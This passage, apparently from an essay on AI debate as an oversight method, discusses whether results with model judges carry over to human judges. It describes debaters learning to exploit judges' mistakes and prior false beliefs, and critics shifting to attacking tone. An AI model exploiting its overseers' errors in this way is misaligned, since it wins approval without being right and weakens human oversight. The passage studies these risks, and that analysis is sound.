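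Other parts of these results may not carry over to human judges. The model judges assessed each answer afresh, so they never learned from their mistakes. A person might notice after 20 long critiques that length had been swaying her, and correct for it. She might also get tired, or adopt a standard that a critic had kept repeating. And she can't vote eight times on every answer in a long training run, so a model that predicts her verdicts would probably judge most debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed. The debaters would then exploit that model's mistakes as well as hers.

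Mathematics also has right answers, and a model judge presumably has no strong feelings about them. Judges in the human debate experiments sometimes began with a false belief that still affected their verdicts after the debate. Debaters trained against such judges might learn to appeal to that belief. Word limits wouldn't prevent this, because a short argument can appeal to it just as well.

Debate could still improve the judgments in the 100-answer example. In 50 of the 60 tone cases, the friendlier answer also contained a factual slip that a critic could have pointed out. Some reviewers might then have started to compare the facts on both sides, which would be formation. If they still chose the friendlier answer, critics would learn that factual objections don't persuade them and might start attacking tone instead. The developer could detect this by tracking which objections succeed, which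 would provide evidence of what influences reviewers without relying on the reasons they write down.
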